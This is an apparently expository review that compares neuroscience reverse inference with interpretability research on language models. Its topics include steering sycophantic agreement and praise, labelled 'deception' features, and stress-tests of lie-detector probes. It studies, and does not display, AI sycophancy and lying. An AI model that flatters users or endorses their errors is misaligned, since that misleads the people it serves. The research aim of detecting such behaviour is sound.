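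Zeroing part of a language model resembles silencing Nif, because later layers suddenly receive input unlike anything they normally get. Models can also compensate immediately, with no change to their weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another attention layer increased its effect on the output. This is surprising because a model never loses a layer in ordinary use.

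*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such *self-repair* in a small model, Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of text by disabling *attention heads*, the components of an attention layer, one at a time. For many heads, especially in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss, but a small, noticeable effect usually remained.

A large drop in performance after ablation may therefore be collateral damage, and a small drop may mean that something else has compensated for the loss of an important part. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss the finches alongside self-repair and distinguish a part's *causal relevance* from its *causal role*. Ablation can show that a part is relevant, but to establish its role, researchers must state what operation they think it performs and predict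 what altering it should and should not change. For instance, if certain units represent what Tom believes, changing them should alter the model's prediction of where Tom will look for the keys but not its answer about where they are.

### Separating agreement from praise

Steering is usually a gentler intervention than zeroing, and it allows predictions of this kind. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used steering to test whether a model's different sycophantic behaviours change together. Their examples are simple arithmetic and factual claims. Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 is *sycophantic agreement*, while agreeing with a user who believes that it is 6 is *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise* is an exaggerated compliment, such as telling a mathematics professor that asking about 18 − 12 was brilliant.

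To rule out honest mistakes, they used only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when nobody had offered an opinion. They supplied the responses themselves, with and without agreement and praise, and recorded the model's activations at the end of each response. They took the difference between the average activations with and without a behaviour as that behaviour's direction.

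In Qwen3-30B, the paper's main model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rises somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Steering was also selective. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often the model agreed with errors by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. For genuine agreement the figures were 8.7 and 0.4, and for praise 9.3 and 0.4. Steering was less selective in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

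The effects shrank on harder questions about common misconceptions. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced this to 45.3%, while genuine agreement fell only from 6.2% to 6.0%. The steering was selective, but its effect was so small that it would be a poor remedy for sycophancy.

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is fairly good. The two have different directions in every layer of every model that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined, and researchers can change one with little effect on the other. The main weakness is that they measured praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective. Their more realistic benchmarks contained no flattery, so the result may not carry over to the way chatbots flatter in ordinary conversation. Still, a developer who trains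 a model to stop flattering users should not expect it to stop endorsing their mistakes.

### Does sycophantic agreement have its own mechanism?

It is less clear that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms. They differ in whether the user's claim is true, so the results might come from two general features, one for agreeing with the user and one for saying something true. Suppose a response's activations contain $+a$ if it agrees and $-a$ if it disagrees, and $+t$ if it is true and $-t$ if it is false, where $a$ and $t$ are perpendicular. Sycophantic agreement then contributes $a - t$, and genuine agreement contributes $a + t$. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the averaging procedure yields directions proportional to these two vectors.

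Their cosine similarity is $(|a|^2 - |t|^2)/(|a|^2 + |t|^2)$, which is close to 1 in layers where the truth feature is weak and 0 where the two features are equally strong. Vennemeyer and colleagues found roughly these values in the early and middle layers.

The same assumption predicts selective steering. Adding $a - t$ pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes make the model more likely to repeat a user's error, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement barely changes. This would explain the selectivity without a separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Researchers could test this account by adding the direction while the model answers questions where no user has stated an opinion. If the model then made more mistakes, the direction would probably include a general push towards falsehood.

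Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that the model has a single, overly strong tendency to agree. They also suggest that developers can reduce agreement with errors without making the model contradict users who are right.

They also help explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. A direction computed from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each, so adding it can change several of them at once even if they have little else in common. Successfully steering behaviours under one label is therefore poor evidence that they are a single kind.

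### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy differently, by apparent motive. They propose that a model may agree in order to keep relations warm (the *passive affiliative* mode), to win approval (*strategic ingratiation*) or to avoid a quarrel (*defensive conflict-avoidant*). They gave the model Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants approval for a misleading report. Each situation appeared with four *system prompts*, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Three prompts each described a person with one of the motives, and the fourth described a balanced, honest person. They then subtracted the activations under the balanced prompt from those under each of the others to isolate the effect of the personality.

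From layer 14, the earliest layer examined, a linear probe identified the modes without error. The written responses were much harder to tell apart. A separate language model that saw only the text named the right condition 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five conditions. One condition, a personality that resisted sycophancy, was the easiest to recognise, at 92.2%. The judge recognised the conflict-avoidant mode only 18.7% of the time and usually mistook it for the affiliative one.

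Jain and colleagues conclude that similar answers come from distinct internal modes. But their probe was almost certain to succeed, because they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed one of four fixed descriptions and before it had written a word. A probe could probably also distinguish four prompts about people who like different kinds of cheese, but that would not show that the model has a separate mechanism for each cheese.

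They anticipated this objection and wrote 80 further situations with no personality prompt, where the pressure came from the circumstances, such as a vulnerable friend wanting reassurance or an opponent threatening retaliation. A new probe distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. The difficulty remains, because the situations now differed in subject matter and the probe could have used that to tell them apart.

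A better test is whether a probe trained on the personality prompts also works on the new situations. Applied directly at layer 18, it scored 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. After the researchers corrected for the overall shift that a personality prompt causes, it scored 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. Something carries over, but it may be little more than a shared topic, since the conflict-avoidant prompt and the situations meant to evoke that mode both mention backlash and confrontation.

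The interventions give only limited evidence that the modes have separate mechanisms. Adding a mode's directions to the model under the balanced prompt reproduced most of the shift for strategic ingratiation. It did so less consistently for the affiliative mode and not reliably for the conflict-avoidant mode. Removing the directions had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer's output. The researchers also disabled 96 attention heads one at a time. Of these, 26 mattered more for the affiliative mode than for the other two, and none mattered specifically for either of the others.

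Some of the heads proved able to substitute for one another, so self-repair could be masking larger contributions. Even so, the paper's summary describes distinct attention circuitry, while its detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads. All three modes also shift the model's activations in a common direction, which accounts for about 40% of the variation that the personality prompts cause. This is at least as good a reason to keep the three modes together as to split them.

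Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect patterns in the text of the situations. They have not yet shown that adding a mode's direction can turn one kind of sycophantic answer into another, and they plan to test this next.

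## Inferring a mental process from activity

Neuroscientists can rarely disable part of a healthy person's brain, so much of their evidence about mental categories comes from recording brain activity while people do tasks. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called *voxels*. It can show that a region becomes active when people read, but this does not establish the reverse, that anyone whose region is active must be reading. Machine-learning researchers make the same kind of reverse inference if they find a "deception" feature active in a language model and conclude that the model is deceiving someone.

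### Reverse inference

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) called this backward step *reverse inference*. He thought that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used it to explain unexpected activity. In one study he cites, the striatum, a region that responds to reward, was more active in rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". This does not follow deductively, because the striatum may also respond to things other than reward.

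Wet streets are still some evidence of rain, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. Let $C$ mean that the mental process is taking place and $A$ that the region is active. Then

$P(C \mid A) = \dfrac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$

Here $P(C)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan, and $P(C \mid A)$ is the *posterior*, its probability given the activity. An ordinary imaging experiment estimates $P(A \mid C)$, how often the region is active when the process takes place. Reverse inference also requires $P(A \mid \neg C)$, how often the region is active when the process is absent, and an experiment on one task can't estimate that.

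Poldrack estimated both for the claim that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, implies language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons with activity inside a 20 mm cube in that area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). If language had a prior probability of 0.5, its posterior probability given the activity is $0.191/(0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69$. Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives the *Bayes factor*, the factor by which the activity multiplies the odds of language. It is about 2.3, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

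The prior should also usually be lower than 0.5, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process in question. With a prior of 0.2, the posterior is only 0.36.

The answer depends heavily on how often other tasks activate the region. The next table keeps the rate for language at 19.1% and varies the rate for other tasks. Of the rates for other tasks, only the 8.5% comes from Poldrack's counts.

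| Other comparisons that activate the region | Posterior, prior 0.5 | Posterior, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 8.5% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 19.1% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.11 |

In the last row, activity in the region is evidence against language, even though language activates the region exactly as often as before.

The size of the region also matters. Poldrack found that activity in a 4 mm cube gave a Bayes factor of 4.5 for language, while activity in a 40 mm cube around the same point gave 1.7. The region researchers commonly call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so activity somewhere within it is weak evidence of language.

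These figures also depend on the categories in the database. BrainMap divided cognition into only a few broad headings, such as memory, attention, language and reasoning, and Poldrack doubted that they matched the organisation of the mind very well. He concluded that strong reverse inferences would have to wait for a detailed cognitive ontology. This limits what the method can contribute to revising mental categories, since phrenologists could also have used Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior for each of their faculties.

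### Subtraction and pure insertion

The whole brain is active all the time, so "active" in these counts means more active in one condition than in another. This comparison uses *subtraction*, a method the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced in the 1860s to time mental processes. To find the regions that retrieve names, a researcher might scan people while they name pictures and again while they only look at them, then subtract the second scan from the first.

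Subtracting the activity in one task from the activity in another isolates a mental process only under an assumption called *pure insertion*, that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. Suppose a region's activity is $v$ when people look at pictures. When they also name the pictures, it is $v + n + i$, where $n$ comes from retrieving the name and $i$ from any change in how they look at the pictures. Subtraction yields $n + i$, so the researcher has to assume that $i$ is zero to attribute the difference to name retrieval. But people probably look at a picture more carefully when they have to name it, so a purely visual region could be mistaken for one that retrieves names.

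Even a clean subtraction does not establish what a region does. In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) give the example of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain. Researchers often study its role in spatial attention, but it also responds to mathematics, cognitive control, language and social tasks. A laboratory that works only on attention could replicate its result for years without discovering these other responses. Varoquaux and colleagues add that, with enough data, nearly any experimental manipulation will produce a statistically significant response in nearly every region.

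### Estimating specificity across many tasks

The obvious remedy is to pool experiments on many different tasks. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues did this in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011), using a program named Neurosynth. It collected 100,953 locations of reported activity from the tables of 3,489 studies. It treated a study as being about pain, for example, if "pain" made up more than one in a thousand words of the text. For each term and brain location, it estimated how often studies of the term reported activity there and how probable the term was given activity there.

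The two estimates often disagreed. Studies of pain and of emotion consistently reported activity in several frontal regions, but activity in some of these regions made it less likely that a study concerned pain or emotion, because other studies reported it even more often (as in the last row of the table above). The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex has a high rate of activity across tasks, so specialists in pain, emotion and cognitive control could easily have each thought it central to their own subject.

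Yarkoni and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the topic from a whole pattern of activity. They tested it on brain maps from 281 people who had done a working-memory task, looked at unpleasant photographs or felt painful heat. The classifier correctly classified 94% of the working-memory maps, 70% of the emotion maps and 65% of the pain maps, compared with the third that random guessing would have got right.

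The classifier correctly identified 94% of the working memory maps, but it also answered "working memory" for 20% of the other maps. It answered "pain" for only 2% of the maps that did not involve pain. The Bayes factor is therefore $0.94/0.20 = 4.7$ for an answer of "working memory" and about 30 for "pain". Of these three categories, pain was the one the classifier missed most often, but an answer of "pain" gave the strongest evidence that the process was present.

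When choosing between pairs of terms drawn from 25 common ones, the classifier was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not tell "executive" from "working memory". Yarkoni and colleagues point out that researchers use these words in much the same papers, so Neurosynth's results depend on how scientists write as well as how brains work, and this failure might not be a reason to merge the two categories. They also acknowledge that Neurosynth's traditional vocabulary does not match the divisions in the brain, and that Neurosynth cannot separate closely related states such as physical and emotional pain.

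Even a specificity estimate is easy to misread. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain. Yarkoni replied in *Still not selective* that a z-score of 12.4 for the link between the region and the term "pain" shows that an association exists, but not how probable pain is when the region is active. That probability could be 95% or 25%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 25% of 10,000 pain studies and 19% of 10,000 other studies. The z-score is about 10, which is very strong evidence of an association. Yet if pain and non-pain studies are equally likely beforehand, the probability of pain given activity is only 57%.

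### Decoding new experiments

Varoquaux and colleagues worked from brain images rather than published coordinates. They pooled 30 studies with 837 participants and 196 experimental conditions, and labelled each condition with every term that applied to it, such as "visual", "faces" and "right hand". Their decoder first learned contrasts between related terms, such as faces against places, then combined these to predict whether each term applied. They repeatedly held out three whole studies, trained the decoder on the rest and used it to predict the terms for those three.

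Testing a decoder on another laboratory's task is demanding, because a decoder that had learned only the quirks of one laboratory's task should fail. This decoder nearly always assigned the right terms and did better than Neurosynth. It also used activity elsewhere in the brain to interpret each region. For example, the inferior temporal gyrus is more active when people recognise objects, and activity in the nearby fusiform gyrus indicates whether the object is a face.

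Most of the terms, however, described what participants saw, heard or moved. The database had too few studies of higher mental processes to test terms for them, and even looking at digits was hard to decode. Predictions were also better for new people in a familiar study than for new studies, so the particular task still influenced the results substantially.

Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, extended the approach to tens of thousands of brain maps from a public repository. They scored their decoder by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random map involving a concept above a random map that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. On a separate test study, the decoder scored 0.80 and Neurosynth 0.62 on the 23 concepts they shared. With the repository's original, less complete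 labels, and 14 shared concepts, the scores were 0.71 and 0.58.

When Menuet and colleagues examined what the decoder relied on, some of its success looked less impressive. It used the fusiform face area to detect face perception, as one would hope, but relied mostly on signs that the participant was pressing a button with the right hand, which is how people usually respond in face experiments. It also failed to distinguish the perception of emotion from the perception of faces, since most experiments on emotion perception use pictures of faces. They expect that it would do badly if people instead heard stories about someone happy or sad.

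With the original labels, their decoder could not detect working memory. Contributors had attached that label to the standard comparison between a hard and an easy memory task, but also to comparisons between the easy task and rest, and to tasks that merely came with instructions. A failure to decode a category may therefore reflect careless labelling, so it is not by itself a reason to drop the category.

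### A "deception" feature

A label on a feature in a language model is a reverse inference, because it leads readers to infer that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "deception" feature is active in 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of plain, honest ones. A researcher who tests it on 100 passages of each kind will find that it is active in 91 passages, of which 90, or 99%, are deceptive.

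Now suppose that the feature also responds to fiction and irony, and that someone runs it on 10,000 passages of ordinary text.

| Kind of passage | Number | Share that activates the feature | Passages that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Fiction or irony | 1,500 | 40% | 600 |
| Plain and honest | 8,400 | 1% | 84 |

Of the 774 passages that activate the feature, only 90 (12%) are deceptive. Excluding fiction and irony, the share would be 52%, so the rarity of deception accounts for much of the drop and the feature's breadth for the rest. The Bayes factor is about 13, far higher than for Broca's area, but the prior probability of deception is only 1%.

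Poldrack advised raising the prior in such cases with independent evidence, such as reaction times. If a second check on the model's behaviour also favoured deception by ten to one, and its errors were unrelated to the feature's, the probability of deception would rise from 12% to 57%.

Researchers check features for specificity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study that Anthropic first released in 2024, a second language model read passages that activated a feature and rated how well they matched the feature's proposed label, from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for a clean match. Reverse inference needs this kind of test, which starts from the activity and checks whether the concept is present. The ratings fell as activation weakened, so a label that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weak ones.

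*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) used the same scale in the opposite direction in a small test of a feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms". The researchers took sentences from each of the four levels and measured the feature's activation, which rose steadily from irrelevant sentences to those about coffee. That is encouraging, but a handful of chosen sentences can't show how often the feature would be active in a large body of text unrelated to coffee.

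### Features for "reasoning" and probes for lies

The risk is greater for abstract labels, because text that involves an abstract process usually has a recognisable style too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that respond more to worked solutions than to ordinary web text. Other researchers had taken such features to represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues picked the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into web text that involved no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, some strongly and some only slightly.

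A second language model helped test 248 of the remaining features by generating possible counterexamples. These were passages without reasoning that might activate a feature strongly, and paraphrases of real reasoning that might barely activate it. The search found counterexamples for all 248. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

These tests show that a large difference in a feature's activity between reasoning and other text is poor grounds for labeling it a reasoning feature. The tests were strict, however, because the second model had up to ten attempts per feature to find counterexamples. A few counterexamples show that a feature is imperfect, but not how often it would mislead anyone. The tests also don't rule out that models represent reasoning across many features at once.

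Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation, which is that the autoencoder's penalty on activity tends to remove anything spread thinly across many directions. Suppose a passage of reasoning adds 3 units along one direction, for the word "wait", and 0.3 units along each of 100 others, for the varied content of the argument. The two contributions have the same total squared size, since $3^2 = 100 \times 0.3^2$. In the idealised case they analyse, the penalty sets every value below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 0.5, so the penalty removes all of the argument's content but not the contribution from "wait".

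Probes have the same weakness when two properties go together in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception. A model that answers honestly is usually also following its instructions and giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so a probe could learn to detect either of these instead of truth. The paper uses several tests to separate them. One tells the model to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but puts the true answer in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and the false answer, 11, in square brackets. Another makes the false answer more probable by giving the model examples in which wrong answers earn points. A third gives the model a character who privately believes something false.

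All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe trained partly on true answers that broke instructions passed all three. The training data were therefore a large part of the problem, and linear probes can do better, at least on the confusions researchers have thought to test.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity correlated with the task, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 10,000 voxels with no real effect will produce about 500 false alarms.

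*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar control. The equivalent of a dead fish is a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method explains the random network as well as the trained one, its explanation is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. Sparse autoencoders have found features that look interpretable in random networks.

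The paper reports three experiments with probes, each comparing a trained model with 100 randomised versions of it. The first tested whether probes on BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, though later layers trended in that direction. In the second, the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

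The third experiment tested whether a small model, Pythia-160M, represents geography. The researchers kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer, and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. A probe on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more, so the trained layers had learned something about geography, but much of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

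A probe can perform well on a random network because the network still gives different words different vectors. The probe can learn that the vector for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network doesn't use that fact. The comparison with the salmon is loose here, because the salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs and a statistical correction removes most of the false alarms. No correction will remove the information that the random network carries about the reviews. The mistake is to conclude that a model has computed something because a probe can read it.

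### Decodable and used information

A trained model may also contain information that it has computed but does not use for the behaviour in question. Suppose a property changes a model's activations only along a direction $w$, and a later component responds only to activations along another direction, $u$. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, a probe can decode the property perfectly even though the property has no effect on the component.

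Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. They also cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour depends on the property. Researchers therefore need an intervention such as ablation to find out whether a model uses information.

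The distinction is one of five principles that Hu and colleagues propose for getting from observations to mechanisms.

1. Treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what a task involved after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to it.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
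3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, as with the zebra finches.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and revise the first choice if necessary. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on one model may find different features, while the larger spaces those features span stay much the same.

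They also warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. The principles are sensible, but they don't specify how much evidence each step requires. Their main use is to identify which step a study has skipped. For instance, a successful probe for deception doesn't answer the second question or address the third.

### What is easier to measure in a model

Bayes' rule applies to a feature as it does to a brain region, and standard experiments cause the same problem in both fields. The face decoder that relied on button presses and the lie detectors that relied on obedience both learned something that usually accompanied their target. The proposed remedies are also similar. Menuet and colleagues want neuroscientists to devise new tasks for each mental process instead of repeating the classic ones, and von Klinski and colleagues want training data in which truth varies independently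 of whatever usually accompanies it.

Specificity is much easier to measure in a model than in a brain. Poldrack could count only the comparisons that other people had chosen to run, publish and enter in a database. A researcher with access to a model can record a feature's activation on millions of passages, including those where it is inactive, and count the false positives directly. The researcher doesn't need to subtract a resting state, because the activations themselves are available. If a feature seems to respond to the word "wait", the researcher can insert the word and check. Random networks are also easy to make, whereas nobody can scan a person with normal anatomy and random connections.

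Which passages should count as false alarms depends on how lying is defined. When a model plays a flat-earther and denies that the earth is round, von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety, since a user who believes the answer is equally misinformed whether or not the model intended to deceive. Someone who thinks lying requires an intention to deceive would count the same answer as acting, and would treat a probe's flag on it as a false alarm.

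## Fear and other emotions in pooled brain studies and in model activations

Researchers who pooled brain-imaging studies found no centres for common emotions such as fear and anger. If each emotion had its own centre, these words would name kinds that people could identify with a scanner. The researchers still disagree about what this finding means for the words. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, is still popularly known as the brain's fear centre, and good experiments lie behind this reputation. Rats that have learned to expect a shock after a tone freeze when they hear it, and the amygdala supports this reaction. A patient with damage to both amygdalae reported no fear when researchers put her near snakes and spiders.

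### The search for emotion centres

Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, pooled imaging studies of fear, disgust, anger, sadness and happiness published between 1990 and 2007. They required an emotion centre to be *consistent*, meaning active whenever people have the emotion, and *specific*, meaning inactive when they have a different one. Reverse inference depends on both. They also separated studies of people feeling an emotion from studies of people perceiving it in someone else.

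The table shows the four most popular proposals and, for each region, the emotions for which it was actually more consistently active than for the others.

| Region | Proposed emotion | Emotions with more consistent activity |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Fear | Perceiving fear, feeling disgust |
| Anterior insula | Disgust | Perceiving disgust, feeling anger |
| Lateral orbitofrontal cortex | Anger | Feeling disgust, perceiving disgust |
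| Anterior cingulate cortex | Sadness | Perceiving fear |

Every region that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. The evidence linking the amygdala to fear was strongest in studies where people perceived fear, but a follow-up test found that other emotions were about equally likely to activate the same spots. When people felt afraid, the amygdala was no more consistently active than chance would predict. In other experiments, its activity even fell while people prepared to give a speech. Lindquist and colleagues think the amygdala responds to things in the outside world that are new, uncertain or important, which would include frightened faces and disgusting photographs.

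Lindquist's *Supplementary Materials* to the paper report that earlier meta-analyses had also found the amygdala consistently active in studies of fear, but with little specificity to fear. Differences in method between the pooled studies might have blurred real boundaries between emotions, but Karama, Armony and Beauregard (2011) found a similar pattern in a single experiment with one procedure. In *Film Excerpts Shown to Specifically Elicit Various Affects Lead to Overlapping Activation*, they showed films to 20 young men and found that different feelings activated overlapping sets of regions.

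The specificity test was very strict, because a region failed if it ever became active for a second emotion. A region active in 90% of fear experiments and 2% of the others would fail, even though its activity would be strong evidence of fear. The weaker comparisons are more informative, and they too are evidence against the amygdala being specific to fear. Left amygdala activity was more likely when people perceived fear or felt disgust than with any other emotion, and right amygdala activity was likely with anger, disgust and fear.

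### Telling emotions apart by whole-brain patterns

Emotions that activate the same brain regions could still differ in their overall patterns of activity. Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, tested this with 377 brain maps from 148 studies and more than 2,000 participants. For each emotion, they estimated where activity tends to peak and which peaks tend to occur together. They then used Bayes' rule to guess the emotion in a study they had left out when fitting the model.

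The method's labels were right 66% of the time on average, where chance is 20%. It correctly labeled 86% of the fear maps but only 43% of the anger maps. However, it also labeled 20% of the non-fear maps "fear", while it labeled only 1% of the non-anger maps "anger". An "anger" label was therefore much stronger evidence that the map really showed that emotion, with a Bayes factor of roughly 40, compared with about 4 for a "fear" label.

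A classifier like this could succeed by detecting differences in experimental procedure instead of emotion. About 90% of the fear studies used visual images, compared with 50% of the sadness studies, in which participants often recalled sad events. When Wager and colleagues controlled for how each study induced the emotion, accuracy fell only to 61%, compared with 32% for guessing from the type of stimulus alone. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out every difference in procedure, but most of the result seems to reflect emotion.

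Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and *arousal*, how intense or activated they are. Unexpectedly, the pattern for happiness across the cortex resembled the one for disgust, while the patterns for disgust and fear, both unpleasant and intense, were very different. An attempt to sort the studies into positive and negative emotions largely failed. Yet Lindquist (2016) notes that valence consistently emerges as a fundamental property when people report their own feelings. Wager and colleagues suggest that valence may be like loudness, which matters a great deal to a listener although the brain has no separate systems for loud and soft sounds. They add that separate groups of neurons within one region may still respond more to good or to bad events.

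### Barrett's interpretation and the replies

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author of both studies, takes the results as evidence against the idea that emotions are categories set by biology. In her theory, the brain continuously represents the state of the body as more or less pleasant and more or less aroused. People use past experience to interpret that state, so one person may experience a racing heart as fear, another as excitement and a third as illness. Attention helps select the interpretation. Emotion words hold each category together, because its instances have little else in common. None of these ingredients is specific to one emotion or to emotion in general.

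Barrett and her colleagues argue that the classifier's success is compatible with this view, even though it seems to suggest that each emotion has a brain signature. They say such a signature summarises a varied population and need not appear in any of its members. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of 20 regions is active in half of all cases of anger and in a fifth of all other cases, independently of the other regions. A classifier that labels a case as anger whenever at least seven regions are active will be right for 94% of the angry cases and 91% of the others. Yet no region is necessary for anger, and all 20 will be active in fewer than one case in a million.

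Barrett's opponents can use the same example. Influenza symptoms vary from patient to patient, and no single symptom is necessary, but influenza is a clear example of a natural kind because one virus causes them all. A reliable statistical pattern can exist with or without a hidden common cause.

Defenders of *basic emotions*, a small set of emotions that humans inherit and share, also reply that their theories don't need a separate brain region for each emotion. In a commentary published with the 2012 meta-analysis, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino argued that functional specialisation does not require a one-to-one mapping between regions and emotions. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of the theory place an emotion's distinctive mechanism in a network, or predict a pattern of bodily responses without naming any brain region. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*,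 a 2017 review, accordingly describes the constructionist conclusion as an interpretation of the meta-analyses.

Another reply is that brain scans are too coarse to rule out cells dedicated to one emotion. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so a scan could miss cells dedicated to fear that sit among cells dedicated to anger. Wager and colleagues admit that they could not examine small groups of cells. They answer that nobody has found neurons in the relevant cortical networks that serve only one emotion, and that some of these networks may have no direct counterpart in other primates. This is a fair challenge to theories that place emotions in old circuits below the cortex, but failing to find dedicated cells with a coarse instrument is weak evidence that none exist.

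The comparison between the theories was also uneven. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that the centre hypothesis makes very specific predictions, while their own is more flexible. Evidence that refutes the centre hypothesis therefore gives only modest support to theirs. The studies justify dropping the phrase "fear centre", at least for anything visible in a scan, but they leave open whether fear itself is a natural kind.

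### LeDoux's new vocabulary for threats

Joseph LeDoux, the neuroscientist who did much of the research that made the amygdala famous, later concluded that "fear" had been the wrong word for what he was studying. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he proposed that neuroscientists study *survival circuits*, which animals use to defend themselves, feed, drink, control their temperature and reproduce. Researchers can investigate these circuits without first deciding which human emotion, if any, each one matches.

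*Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014) applied this to the experiments with tones and shocks. LeDoux proposed keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling of being afraid and using other words for the processes that detect and respond to danger.

| Usual term | LeDoux's term |
|---|---|
| Fear conditioning | Threat conditioning |
| Fear response, such as freezing | Defensive response |
| Fear circuit | Defensive circuit |
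| Feeling of fear | Fear |

LeDoux's reason was partly linguistic. Researchers had used "fear" as a technical name for a state that links a threat to a response, with no claim about consciousness. Readers took the word in its ordinary sense and concluded that the amygdala produces the feeling. LeDoux had used the word this way himself and accepted that his writing had added to the confusion. McDermott saw the same problem in a program loop called "UNDERSTAND", though "fear" misled readers about a rat's brain rather than a program.

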